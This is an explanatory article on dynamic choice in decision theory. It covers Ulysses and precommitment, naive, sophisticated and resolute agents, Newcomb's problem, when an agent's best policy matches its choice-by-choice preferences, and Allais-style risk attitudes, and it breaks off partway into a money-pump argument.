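# Can an agent rationally follow a policy while preferring a different action at a given choice?

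## What does it mean to follow a policy while preferring another action?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should fit with its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The simplest problems involve a single choice, but often one choice leads to another. The agent can then settle on a policy (or plan), which is a rule that fixes what it does at every choice it might reach. A policy that looks best beforehand can require an action that the agent, when the time comes, likes less than another it could take. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether it can be rational to take that action.

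The usual illustration comes from Homer. Ulysses is sailing home to Ithaca, and his route passes an island where the Sirens sing so sweetly that sailors who hear them want to stay. He would like to hear the song and sail past. He also knows that once he hears it he will want to steer towards the island. He can sail unbound, or he can have his crew tie him to the mast, which is uncomfortable and a little shameful but will get him home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents his situation as a decision tree, a diagram of the choices, chance events and outcomes an agent may meet, in order:

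```
First choice, before the island
 |
 |-- be tied to the mast ------> reaches Ithaca, some humiliation
 |
 |-- sail unbound
      |
      Second choice, at the island
       |
       |-- steer home ---------> reaches Ithaca, no humiliation
       |
       |-- stay ---------------> life with the Sirens
```

Ulysses reaches the second choice only if he sails unbound, so he has three policies to compare.

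| Policy | Outcome | Rank before sailing |
|---|---|---|
| Sail unbound, then steer home | Ithaca, no humiliation | 1 |
| Be tied to the mast | Ithaca, some humiliation | 2 |
| Sail unbound, then stay | Life with the Sirens | 3 |

The ranking in the last column is an *ex ante* judgement, which Ulysses makes before the first choice and before any later information arrives. He makes a judgement at the choice when he reaches the island, based on what he knows and wants at that point. By then the song has affected him, and he ranks staying above steering home.

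Ulysses's case is interesting because he predicted his own change of mind. People often drop plans because of news they did not expect. In an example from Alberts's *Bratman on Intending*, someone intends to see a film but finds the cinema closed. There is nothing puzzling about dropping that plan. Ulysses gets no such news, since everything else also goes as he predicted.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

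A naive agent picks the policy that now looks best without asking whether he will keep to it. Naive Ulysses treats all three rows of the table as open to him, chooses the top one and gives the crew no orders. At the island he reconsiders, prefers to stay, and stays. He ends up with the outcome he had ranked last, although at each choice he did what he preferred at the time. Some writers call this myopic choice.

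A sophisticated agent predicts what he will prefer later and plans only what he will then carry out. He reasons backwards from the end of the tree. Ulysses will certainly choose to stay once he reaches the island, so sailing unbound leads to the Sirens. This rules out the top row of the table, because he will not do what it prescribes. Two rows remain, and he prefers the one with the mast. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, applied the same reasoning to a consumer who expects to abandon a spending plan and argued that he should look for the best plan among those he will actually follow. Strotz believed nobody had analysed the problem before, and he used Ulysses' orders to the crew as the paper's epigraph.

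Few people would call using the rope unwise. Still, sophisticated Ulysses doesn't get the outcome he most wanted, and only because of what he himself would do at the island.

A resolute agent adopts the policy it judges best in advance and follows it even when it later prefers another action. A resolute Ulysses would sail past the Sirens unbound, hear their song, want to stay, and steer home anyway. Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction* contrasts the resolute agent, whose plan constrains its later choices, with the sophisticated agent, who can adopt only a plan it would later choose to carry out.

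The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the idea of resolute choice in 1990, mainly for agents with unusual attitudes to risk. He thought agents could be resolute only in some situations. On Lotito's reading, he expected resolve where failing to be resolute would be worse for both the earlier self who plans and the later self who acts. This makes Ulysses a slightly awkward example, because the song changes what he cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry places him outside the conditions under which resolute and sophisticated choice diverge. His decision tree is good enough to define the terms, but a defender of resolute choice need not think that he should have trusted himself without the rope.

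The two approaches differ on whether the past may bear on the second choice. McClennen uses the term separability for the condition that the agent evaluate that choice as if the voyage began at the island, so that only the outcomes still ahead count. A sophisticated agent follows this condition, while a resolute agent rejects it and treats the fact that he reached the island under a plan as relevant to what he does there.

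### Resolve and the rope

Ulysses, tied to the mast, is not following a policy against his preference. He may strain at the ropes and beg the crew to turn, but the ropes leave him no choice to make. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) grants that Ulysses successfully manages himself over time but denies that he governs himself, because being tied to the mast blocks his self-governance when the Sirens call.

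Other devices leave the option available but make it less attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who wants to save for retirement but, whenever it is time to save, prefers to spend the money on another trifle. She might join a scheme at work that pays part of her wages into a fund and charges a stiff penalty for withdrawals. If the penalty is large enough, she no longer prefers to spend the money, so she is doing what she most prefers when she leaves it in the fund. Strotz used "precommitment" for both irrevocable arrangements and self-imposed penalties. One of his own precommitments was to take his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest.

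An agent who relies on resolve can still take the other action, and still prefers it. But if Ulysses, hearing the song, cares so much about keeping his resolutions that he would rather steer home, all things considered, then he is acting on his preference and there is no conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects to resolute choice on these grounds. If an agent values honouring earlier commitments, that value arguably belongs in the description of the outcomes, and so is already part of the agent's preference. The hard case is an agent who has already counted the value of honouring commitments and still prefers the other action.

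Many economists define preference as just a pattern of choice, so by their definition nobody ever chooses against their preference. Most philosophers and decision theorists define it as a judgement that one option is more desirable or choice-worthy than another. The question makes sense under the second definition, though they dispute whether an agent can knowingly choose what it judges less desirable.

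### Three claims that cannot all hold

Suppose an agent foresees that the policy that ranks best in advance will prescribe, at some later choice, an action the agent will then like less than an available alternative. Each of the following claims about this case is plausible.

1. The agent was rational to adopt the policy.
2. Rationality requires the agent to take the action it prefers at each choice.
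3. If an agent is rational to adopt a policy, and nothing unforeseen happens, it can rationally carry the policy out.

The first and third claims imply that the agent can rationally take the prescribed action when the time comes, but the second implies that it cannot, because it then prefers a different action. So at least one of the claims is false in cases of this kind.

The ranking supports the first claim, because the agent believes, when it decides, that no other policy has a better outcome. Strotz supports the second, holding that it is not rational to keep following a plan merely because it was optimal earlier, if it is no longer optimal now. Bratman gives a reason for the third. Someone who rationally plans a series of actions supposes, at least implicitly, that each will be rationally permissible when its time comes. It would be odd to plan the series while thinking that one of the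 actions will be a mistake even without new information.

A sophisticated agent resolves the problem by giving up the first claim. On this view, it was never rational for Ulysses to plan to sail unbound and steer home, because he could see that he would not keep to the plan. A resolute agent gives up the second claim and holds that a good plan can make it rational to do what one then prefers less. Alberts draws much the same distinction in summarising an earlier essay by Bratman. Both agents accept a principle that links forming a plan to expecting to follow it, but only the sophisticated agent accepts what Bratman calls the standard view, on which instrumental rationality depends on how the agent ranks its options at the time of action.

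One can also give up the third claim and say that it may be rational for an agent to adopt a policy but irrational to carry it out. Mintoff (1996) mentions threats as a case that seems to support this view. Forming the intention to retaliate may be rational if it is likely to deter an attack, but if the attack comes anyway, retaliating may do the agent no good.

### Expected utility

Ulysses can rank his policies by comparing their results because he is certain what each one will lead to. When outcomes depend on chance, decision theorists usually rank options by expected utility, which is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

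The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She assigns utility 1 to studying and passing, −8 to studying and failing, 5 to having fun and passing, and −2 to having fun and failing. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not.

- Studying: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Not studying: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

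Studying ranks higher. The numbers are meaningful only relative to one another, so doubling them all or adding ten to each would not change the ranking.

An agent can apply the same calculation to whole policies. A policy's expected utility at the start is the average utility of the outcomes it might lead to, weighted by the probabilities the agent assigns at that point. At a later choice, the agent can calculate the expected utility of each action still available, using what it has learned since. The policy with the highest expected utility at the start may require an action that now has lower expected utility than another.

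### Newcomb's problem and two decision theories

Studying makes the student more likely to pass, and it is also evidence that she will pass. Which of these facts the probabilities represent doesn't matter in her case, but it does in Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to the literature in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), which asks readers to imagine a being whose predictions of their choices they have every reason to trust.

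An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A being has already predicted the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

| | Predicted one-boxing | Predicted two-boxing |
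|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an act should be judged by the outcomes to be expected given that one does it. The weight on each outcome is its probability conditional on the act. Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the prediction is right, whichever way it went, and suppose that utility is proportional to money. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works out the result:

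- One-boxing: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000
- Two-boxing: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

So EDT favours one-boxing by a wide margin. With these payoffs, it favours one-boxing whenever the agent's confidence in the prediction exceeds 50.05%, so the predictor need not be very good.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an act should be judged by what it would bring about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, the probabilities in the calculation must then reflect the act's causal influence on the world and leave out whatever the act merely indicates. Taking one box cannot put money into it, since the being has already filled it or left it empty. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the million is there. Because the act has no influence on the contents, *q* is the same for both options:

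- One-boxing: 1,000,000 × *q*
- Two-boxing: 1,000,000 × *q* + 1,000

Causal decision theory favours taking both boxes because doing so yields $1,000 more, whatever the probability *q* that the opaque box contains the million. One-boxers reply that they nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while two-boxers nearly always leave with $1,000. Two-boxers answer that one-boxers were offered better boxes and would have left with $1,000 more had they taken both. Philosophers have reached no consensus after more than fifty years.

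Suppose instead that the agent chooses a policy before the being makes its prediction, and that the prediction depends on what sort of chooser the agent is then. Adopting a policy can now affect what goes into the box. If the agent will keep to whichever policy it adopts, and the being is right 95% of the time, then one-boxing as a policy is worth 950,000 and two-boxing as a policy is worth 51,000, this time by CDT's own standards. Yet once the boxes are on the table, CDT ranks taking both of them higher. The agent still wants money just as much as before, and nothing like the song has changed its mind. A causal decision theorist can respond, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes, that an agent does well to train itself beforehand to be a one-boxer, even though taking only the opaque box remains irrational. Applied to a policy, this response amounts to giving up the third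 claim.

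## When does the best policy consist of the actions preferred at each choice?

Most plans never put the person who makes them in Ulysses's position. Suppose a prospector has to decide whether to drill at a site. She thinks there is oil with probability 0.3. Drilling costs 40 and oil is worth 100, so she gains 60 if she strikes oil and loses 40 if she doesn't, and her utility is proportional to money. Before she decides, a geologist will give her the result of a free test. The result is positive with probability 0.9 if there is oil and 0.2 if there is not. The four possible combinations then have these probabilities:

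| | Oil | No oil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Negative result | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.59 |

A policy fixes what she does after each result, so she has four to choose from.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected utility in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Drill only if positive | 0.27 × 60 + 0.14 × (−40) | 10.6 |
| Never drill | | 0 |
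| Always drill | 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × (−40) | −10 |
| Drill only if negative | 0.03 × 60 + 0.56 × (−40) | −20.6 |

The best policy is to drill only if the result is positive. Now the result arrives, and she updates her beliefs in the standard Bayesian way, replacing each probability with the probability conditional on what she has learned. Drilling then has these expected utilities:

- After a positive result, the probability of oil is 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.659, and drilling is worth 0.659 × 60 + 0.341 × (−40) ≈ 25.9.
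- After a negative result, the probability of oil is 0.03 / 0.59 ≈ 0.051, and drilling is worth 0.051 × 60 + 0.949 × (−40) ≈ −34.9.

Not drilling is worth 0 whichever result she gets, so she prefers to drill after a positive result and not to drill after a negative one, as her best policy prescribes.

### Four notions of agreement

A policy can "agree" with later preferences in several senses, and Schwarz distinguishes some of them in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* using two definitions. A policy is choosable if an agent who could select a whole policy at once could rationally pick it. The prospector would be in that position if she had to leave binding instructions with a drilling crew before the test. A policy is implementable if the agent could rationally choose each act it prescribes when the choice arises. The prospector faces such a choice when she stands at the site knowing the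 test result.

| Notion | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Stable continuation | If a policy is choosable at the start, the rest of it is still choosable at any later point, once the agent has carried out the earlier parts. |
| Implementability | Every choosable policy is implementable. |
| Act-by-act maximisation | If a policy has maximal expected utility, each of its acts has maximal expected utility when the agent reaches it. |
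| No gain from one departure | The agent cannot do better by departing from the policy at one choice and keeping to it everywhere else. |

According to Schwarz, stable continuation is the most popular version in the literature. Huntley and Troffaes (2011) study a slightly stronger form in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*. They imagine someone who can take scones or go on to a choice between cake and ice cream. If she plans to pass up the scones and have ice cream, she should also pick ice cream when cake or ice cream is the only choice she faces.

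Schwarz thinks implementability matters more than stable continuation, which concerns the agent's attitude to the rest of a policy after she has started it. He sees no reason to care about that attitude if starting the policy was irrational.

At the last choice, the rest of the policy is a single act, so comparing acts is the same as comparing whole continuations. At earlier choices, the value of an act depends on what the agent expects to do afterwards. If the prospector could choose whether to have the test, the value of having it would depend on her later drilling decision: 10.6 if she expected to drill only after a positive result, and −10 if she expected to drill regardless.

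The test of a single departure is the easiest to apply, because it holds the rest of the policy fixed. Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* traces it to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, and game theorists now rely on it heavily. It applies to one policy at a time, whereas the other three notions are claims about every policy that is choosable or best.

Some connections between the four hold almost by definition. If "rational" means "has maximal expected utility" for both policies and acts, implementability and act-by-act maximisation are the same requirement. They differ under some versions of causal decision theory, which require more of a rational choice than maximal expected utility. If the agent maximises expected utility and can tell her choices apart, stable continuation implies that she can't gain from a single departure, because departing once and then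 returning to the policy is one of the continuations she has already compared.

A policy may not be the best even if changing any single action wouldn't improve it, because an improvement may require two changes at once. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe an agent who chooses left or right, forgets which it chose, and chooses again. Going right twice is best. Going left twice is worse, but changing only one of the two lefts doesn't help.

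Stable continuation and implementability can each hold without the other. Schwarz gives a case with a predictor in which only stable continuation holds, and Piccione and Rubinstein give one with a forgetful agent in which only implementability holds.

### Why the four coincide for an expected-utility maximiser

None of these gaps can open for an agent like the prospector. She maximises expected utility, her utilities are stable, she updates in the Bayesian way, her memory is perfect, and her surroundings react only to what she does. Call the expected utility of a policy its value. The proof rests on one equation:

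value in advance = P(positive) × value after a positive result + P(negative) × value after a negative result

This gives 0.41 × 25.9 + 0.59 × 0 ≈ 10.6 for drilling only if positive, and 0.41 × 25.9 + 0.59 × (−34.9) ≈ −10 for always drilling. Both match the figures in the table of policies.

The equation is true because a policy's value in advance is a sum with one term for each possible outcome, its utility times its probability. The probability of getting a positive result and striking oil is the probability of a positive result times the probability of oil given that result, or 0.41 × 0.659 ≈ 0.27. The probabilities in the other terms factor in the same way. If we collect the terms that involve a positive result and factor out 0.41, the remaining sum is the value the prospector will calculate after a positive result. The two values are equal only because she then uses conditional probabilities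 and gives the outcomes the same utilities as before. The equation also holds for more than two possible results.

A policy that is best in advance has stable continuation, meaning that it has a best continuation at every choice it might lead to. If it didn't, then after some piece of information, received with probability *p* > 0, the agent would prefer a different continuation worth *g* more. By the equation, switching to that continuation only after that information would raise the policy's value in advance by *p* × *g*, so the original policy would not have been best. For example, a prospector who plans never to drill would find, after a positive result, that drilling is better by 25.9. Planning to drill in that case raises the value of her policy by 0.41 × 25.9 ≈ 10.6.

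This step also assumes that the agent can follow the new policy, which requires her to recognise the information when it comes and remember what she has done so far. It further assumes that the switch has no side effects. If changing what the prospector would do after a positive result also changed the probability of a positive result, or her fortunes after a negative one, the switch would no longer gain *p* × *g* and might produce a loss.

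An alternative act and whatever the agent would do after it form a continuation, and no continuation is better than the policy's own. If she takes the prescribed act, she can expect the full value of the rest of the policy, because she will still find the rest best, or tied for best, when she comes to it. The prescribed act therefore has maximal expected utility, so the policy satisfies act-by-act maximisation and, for this agent, implementability. She also gains nothing by departing once and then returning to the policy, since that too is a continuation.

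The argument can also start from single departures and arrive at whole policies. Suppose that no single departure from the policy would be a gain at any choice in the tree. At a last choice, only a single departure is possible, so the policy's act there is best. One choice earlier, any rival continuation consists of an act followed by last choices. Replacing those last choices with the policy's own makes the rival no worse. The rival can then differ from the policy only in its first act, so it is no better than the policy, and the policy's continuation is best here too. Repeating this step back to the first choice shows that the whole policy is best in advance.

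Battigalli (2026) calls this equivalence the One-Deviation Principle in *Rational Planning in Multistage Games*. His proof uses folding back, which is sophisticated Ulysses's backward reasoning with an expected utility calculated for each choice.

Battigalli applies it to a player who can take a sure 2 or enter a game with a second player, in which each picks one of two options. She gets 3 if both pick the first, 1 if both pick the second, and 0 if they differ. She treats the other player's choice as a chance event, with both options equally likely. The first option is then worth 1.5 to her and the second 0.5, so entering is worth 1.5 and she takes the sure 2 instead.

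Ulysses had to give up his favourite policy when he folded back, but the prospector can keep hers. She would pick the same policy whether or not she predicted her later choices, and she needs no resolve to carry it out. So naive, sophisticated and resolute choice all lead her to the same acts. The three claims about adopting and carrying out a policy are also consistent in her case, because her best policy never prescribes an act she likes less than an alternative.

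It also makes planning much easier. If the geologist's test had ten possible results, the prospector would have 1,024 policies to compare, but she could find the best one by making ten separate decisions about whether to drill. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) note in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that efficient algorithms can find the best policy when the agent has perfect memory. They prove that the problem is NP-hard when the agent may forget. No efficient general method is known for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

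### Choices the policy avoids

The two directions of the proof cover different choices. A policy that is best in advance needs to pick the right action only at choices it might lead to. For the single-departure test to show that a policy is best, the policy must pass it at every choice, including those it would never lead to.

To see why, let the prospector decide first whether to have the test. Suppose her policy is to have no test and not drill, with the perverse instruction to drill only after a negative result if she does have the test. This policy is worth 0. She can expect −20.6 if she has the test and then follows the instruction, and −10 if she drills without the test. Neither departure at the first choice improves on the policy, although she could expect 10.6 by having the test and drilling only after a positive result. The fault appears only at the choices after the test, which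 she never reaches if she follows the policy.

A similar issue arises when the agent receives information to which she had assigned probability zero. Because she thought it impossible, what she planned to do on receiving it made no difference to her policy's value. She can't use conditional probability for guidance either. The textbook *Sequential Games* (2026) lets a player form new beliefs after such a surprise, unconstrained by the old ones. The proof doesn't require her choice at that point to match her plan.

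### What the agreement depends on

In the table of policies, planning to drill after a positive result adds 10.6 to a policy's value, whatever the prospector plans for a negative one. The value rises from 0 to 10.6 if she plans not to drill after a negative result, and from −20.6 to −10 if she plans to drill. The statistician Leonard Savage made this kind of independence a postulate of rational preference, often called the sure-thing principle. If two policies differ only in what happens when some event occurs, the agent's ranking of them should not depend on what happens under both when it does not occur.

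*Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2010) shows that an agent's earlier and later preferences agree throughout if and only if her preferences in advance satisfy this postulate and she updates in the Bayesian way. The economist Peter Hammond had already reached a similar result by requiring consistent choice across all decision trees. Siniscalchi's result assumes a condition much like McClennen's separability, so a resolute agent need not accept the conclusion.

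An agent also needs to rank all her options. Huntley and Troffaes prove that their form of stable continuation requires a complete ranking, and one of their examples can show why. Taking a waterproof on a walk is worth 10 if it rains and 15 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home is worth 5 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry. Before deciding, the walker can buy a newspaper with a forecast, at a cost of 1. Suppose she has no probabilities for rain and rejects a policy only when another does better whatever the weather and the forecast.

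In advance, she rejects the policy of buying the newspaper and taking the waterproof regardless of the forecast, because it yields 9 or 14, while taking the waterproof without buying the newspaper yields 10 or 15. But once she has bought the newspaper, she has no objection to taking the waterproof after either forecast, since 9 and 14 are not worse in every case than 4 and 19. She can therefore carry out the policy she rejected even though she finds each step acceptable.

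Utilities can also shift in less dramatic cases than the Sirens. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives the example of agents that plan over a sliding horizon. Suppose an agent always cares only about the current day and the next, and tomorrow it can take a payoff of 1 immediately or wait a day for 5. Today it plans to take the 1, because the 5 lies beyond its horizon. Tomorrow it will prefer to wait. An agent that cares about everything up to a fixed date doesn't have this problem.

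The same authors call a model "dualistic" if the agent affects the environment only through its acts and the environment contains no other information about the agent. They consider such models accurate for a chess program but often inaccurate for agents in the real world, whose choices others may be able to predict.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as having perfect recall if it can work out, from its present situation alone, which choices it has faced and what it did at each. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) observe that under perfect recall, judging one action at a time makes no difference to the outcome.

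The proof also assumes that the agent trusts herself. In an earlier post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz lists as one condition for agreement that the agent knows she will choose rationally whenever she reaches a choice.

A different conflict appears when each of the assumptions fails:

| Assumption | Conflict when it fails |
|---|---|
| The agent ranks all policies and acts by expected utility. | An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can pick a policy in advance and then dislike its next act once some outcomes have dropped out. |
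| Its utilities are stable. | Like Ulysses at the island, the agent comes to prefer another act although it has learned nothing unexpected. |
| It updates by conditional probabilities. | A prospector who plans to drill after a positive result, but then ignores the result and sticks with 0.3, will value drilling at −10 and decline. |
| Nobody rewards it for its intentions. | The agent can profit from intending an act that it will have no reason to perform once it has the reward. |
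| Nobody acts on predictions of its choices. | In Newcomb's problem, a policy of one-boxing can earn the million, but causal decision theory favours taking both boxes once they are on the table. |
| It has perfect recall. | A driver who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next may want to abandon the best policy on reaching an exit. |
| What happens after one piece of information does not depend on what it would do after another. | A policy of paying in one case may be best because it brings a reward in another, and the agent may then find itself in the case where it only pays. |
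| It expects to choose well later. | A prospector who expects to drill whatever the test shows will turn down a free test, even though her best policy begins with it. |
| The tree is finite, or the distant future matters little. | If only working every day forever earns a reward, working on a single day gains nothing, so a policy of idling passes the test of one departure. |

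## Can an agent who weighs risk unusually keep to its plan?

The prospector can keep to her best policy partly because she ranks every gamble by expected utility. Many people don't, and the French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known exception in 1953. He compared four gambles:

| | Probability 0.01 | Probability 0.10 | Probability 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
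| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Gamble 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because it makes them millionaires for certain. But they prefer gamble 4 to gamble 3, because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. No utilities fit both preferences. Gamble 1 has higher expected utility than gamble 2 only if 0.11 × u($1M) is greater than 0.10 × u($5M) + 0.01 × u($0), and gamble 4 has higher expected utility than gamble 3 only if 0.11 × u($1M) is less than that sum.

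The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory describes all rational preferences. Anyone who thinks Allais's preferences are rational has to explain what someone with them should do when the choice comes in two stages.

### The choice in two stages

The statistician Howard Raiffa set up such a case in 1968. As Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, recounts it, an agent will draw one ball from an urn that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball pays a prize that she knows beforehand. A white ball lets her choose between $1M for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5M. Suppose that the prize for an orange ball is also $1M:

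```
Draw a ball
 |
 |-- orange (0.89) ------> $1M
 |
 |-- white (0.11)
      |
      Choice
       |
       |-- play safe ----> $1M
       |
       |-- gamble
            |
            |-- 10/11 ---> $5M
            |
            |-- 1/11 ----> $0
```

A plan to play safe gives her $1M whatever happens, which is gamble 1. A plan to gamble gives her $5M with probability 0.10 (0.11 × 10/11), $1M with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01, which is gamble 2. If an orange ball paid nothing, the same two plans would be gambles 3 and 4.

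At 8:55 the agent announces what she will do if she draws a white ball. She draws one at 9:00 and chooses at 9:05. Raiffa asked whether her choice should depend on what an orange ball would have paid, and whether her announcement should differ from her choice. Someone who answers no to both cannot have Allais's preferences, because she would announce the same thing whatever an orange ball paid.

Someone who does have them announces that she will play safe if an orange ball pays $1M and gamble if it pays nothing. Yet by 9:05 her options are the same in both versions. If she then considers only what lies ahead and prefers one option to the other, she will go back on her announcement in one of the versions.

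### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a theory in 2013 that permits Allais's preferences. An agent who follows it has utilities and probabilities like anyone else, and also a risk function *r*, which turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. To evaluate a gamble, she starts from the utility of its worst outcome. She then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the weight of her chance of doing at least that well. If the utilities from worst to best are u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, the gamble's risk-weighted expected utility is

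u₁ + r(probability of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(probability of at least u₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the agent maximizes expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the agent counts a one-in-two chance of an improvement as worth only a quarter of the improvement's value, so it is cautious.

Take a cautious agent with this second risk function, and let her utilities be 0 for nothing, 1 for $1M and 1.4 for $5M. In Raiffa's tree, with $1M for an orange ball, her calculations are:

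| | Play safe | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | 1 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.4 ≈ 0.984 |
| At the choice | 1 | (10/11)² × 1.4 ≈ 1.157 |

So she plans to play safe but prefers to gamble after drawing a white ball. Before the draw, a plan to gamble lowers her chance of at least $1M from 1 to 0.99, which reduces the plan's value to her by about 0.02. The 0.10 chance of $5M has a weight of only 0.01, so it adds 0.004. After a white ball, the greater risk of getting less than $1M reduces the gamble's value by about 0.17, but the chance of $5M is now 10/11 and has a weight of 0.83, which adds about 0.33.

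An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose the gamble both in advance, when its expected utility is 1.03 against 1 for the safe option, and at the choice, when it is about 1.27 against 1. If an orange ball pays nothing, the cautious agent also plans to gamble, since 0.10² × 1.4 = 0.014 is more than 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and she keeps to her plan. Her plan conflicts with her later preference only when an orange ball pays $1M. Unlike Ulysses, she has the same tastes throughout. She has learned only that the ball is white, and her plan covered that case.

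### Hammond's argument

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that only agents who maximise expected utility can avoid such conflicts in every decision tree. A simplified version of his argument has three premises.

- **Separability.** At a later choice, the agent chooses as she would if that choice were the whole problem.
- **Dynamic consistency.** She does what she planned to do.
- **Reduction to normal form.** She chooses between plans exactly as she would choose between the gambles they amount to, if someone offered her those gambles directly.

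Suppose she prefers A to B when offered only those two. Now suppose the same choice comes later in a decision tree, where she reaches it with probability *p* and otherwise receives C. Separability implies that she takes A if she reaches the choice. Dynamic consistency implies that she planned to take it. Reduction then implies that she prefers a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and otherwise C to the same gamble with B in place of A. This reasoning works for every A, B, C and *p*, so mixing two options with the same third option can never reverse her preference. Decision theorists call this condition Independence. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, distinguishes several versions of it and notes that a suitably strong one yields expected utility theory if preferences are also complete, transitive and continuous.

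The cautious agent prefers the gamble to $1M when those are her only options, but she prefers a certain $1M to the mixture that contains the gamble. She must therefore break one of the three premises in Raiffa's tree. If she is naive, she breaks dynamic consistency by planning to play safe and then gambling. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she will gamble, plans for it, and keeps to her plan. But she gives up reduction, because she would have chosen the certain $1M over gamble 2 if offered the two directly.

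### Risks already borne and plans already made

The economist Mark Machina rejected separability in 1989. On his view, an agent who cares about the overall shape of a gamble should not treat the rest of a tree as a new problem once part of the risk is over, because she has borne that risk and it still counts. Lotito explains that, at the choice, the agent puts the whole original gamble back into her calculation, including the 0.89 chance of $1M that did not come up. The cautious agent then compares 1 with 0.984 at 9:05, as she did at 8:55, and plays safe.

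McClennen's resolute agent also breaks separability, but she plays safe because that is what she planned to do. Lotito considers the two proposals substantially equivalent, since both lead to the same choices. They differ, though, on whether the agent acts against her preference. Machina's agent does not, because her preference at 9:05 already takes account of the risk she has borne. McClennen's agent may prefer the gamble at 9:05 and still turn it down. The proposals would also differ for someone who never thought ahead and found herself holding a white ball. Machina's reason for playing safe would still apply, since she would have borne the same risk as everyone else, but McClennen's would not, since she would have no plan to keep.

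A defender of separability can object to both. Two people at 9:05 could have the same tastes, beliefs and options, but one would have won $1M with an orange ball and the other would have won nothing. Machina tells the first to play safe and the second to gamble. It is hard to see why a prize that neither can now win should make that difference. Machina answers that separability assumes an agent can evaluate the parts of a gamble one at a time, and someone with Allais's preferences has already denied this because she cares how the parts combine.

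Resolve also faces a practical doubt about whether it is psychologically feasible. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats this as a fundamental problem, and quotes McClennen's description of resolve as a cooperative arrangement between the agent's present self and her later selves. Sophisticated choice needs no such cooperation, because each self does what is best for it, given what the later selves will do. This corresponds to what game theorists call a subgame perfect equilibrium.

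### Wise choice

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz defends a position between these two, which he calls wise choice. The agent reasons backwards from the end of the tree, as a sophisticated agent does, but she predicts her later choices differently. She uses her present preferences conditional on the situation in which she would be choosing (Rabinowicz 2020, *Between Sophistication and Resolution*). That situation can include what she has done, what she might have done and what she planned.

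A sophisticated version of the cautious agent asks whether she prefers $1M or the gamble, and predicts that she will gamble. A wise version asks which she prefers supposing that she has planned to play safe, has missed a 0.89 chance of $1M and is now holding a white ball. If she prefers the $1M on that supposition, she can predict that she will play safe, so she can carry out her best plan. If she still prefers the gamble, she has to drop the plan, as a sophisticated agent would.

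Wise choice therefore violates separability, because the past can affect what it is rational to do later. It also violates reduction, because an agent can't always carry out the plan whose overall gamble she likes best. Rabinowicz concludes that one can turn wise choice into sophisticated choice by describing the decision problem differently, but that doing so has drawbacks and limits.

### Gustafsson's money pump

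To argue that certain preferences are irrational, philosophers often design a money pump, a series of offers that leads someone with those preferences to pay for what she could have kept for free. Gustafsson adapts one from Hammond's tree. In terms of Raiffa's urn, the agent starts with $1M whichever ball she draws. Before the draw, an exploiter offers to leave her alone for a small fee. If she refuses and draws a white ball, he offers to swap her $1M for the gamble.

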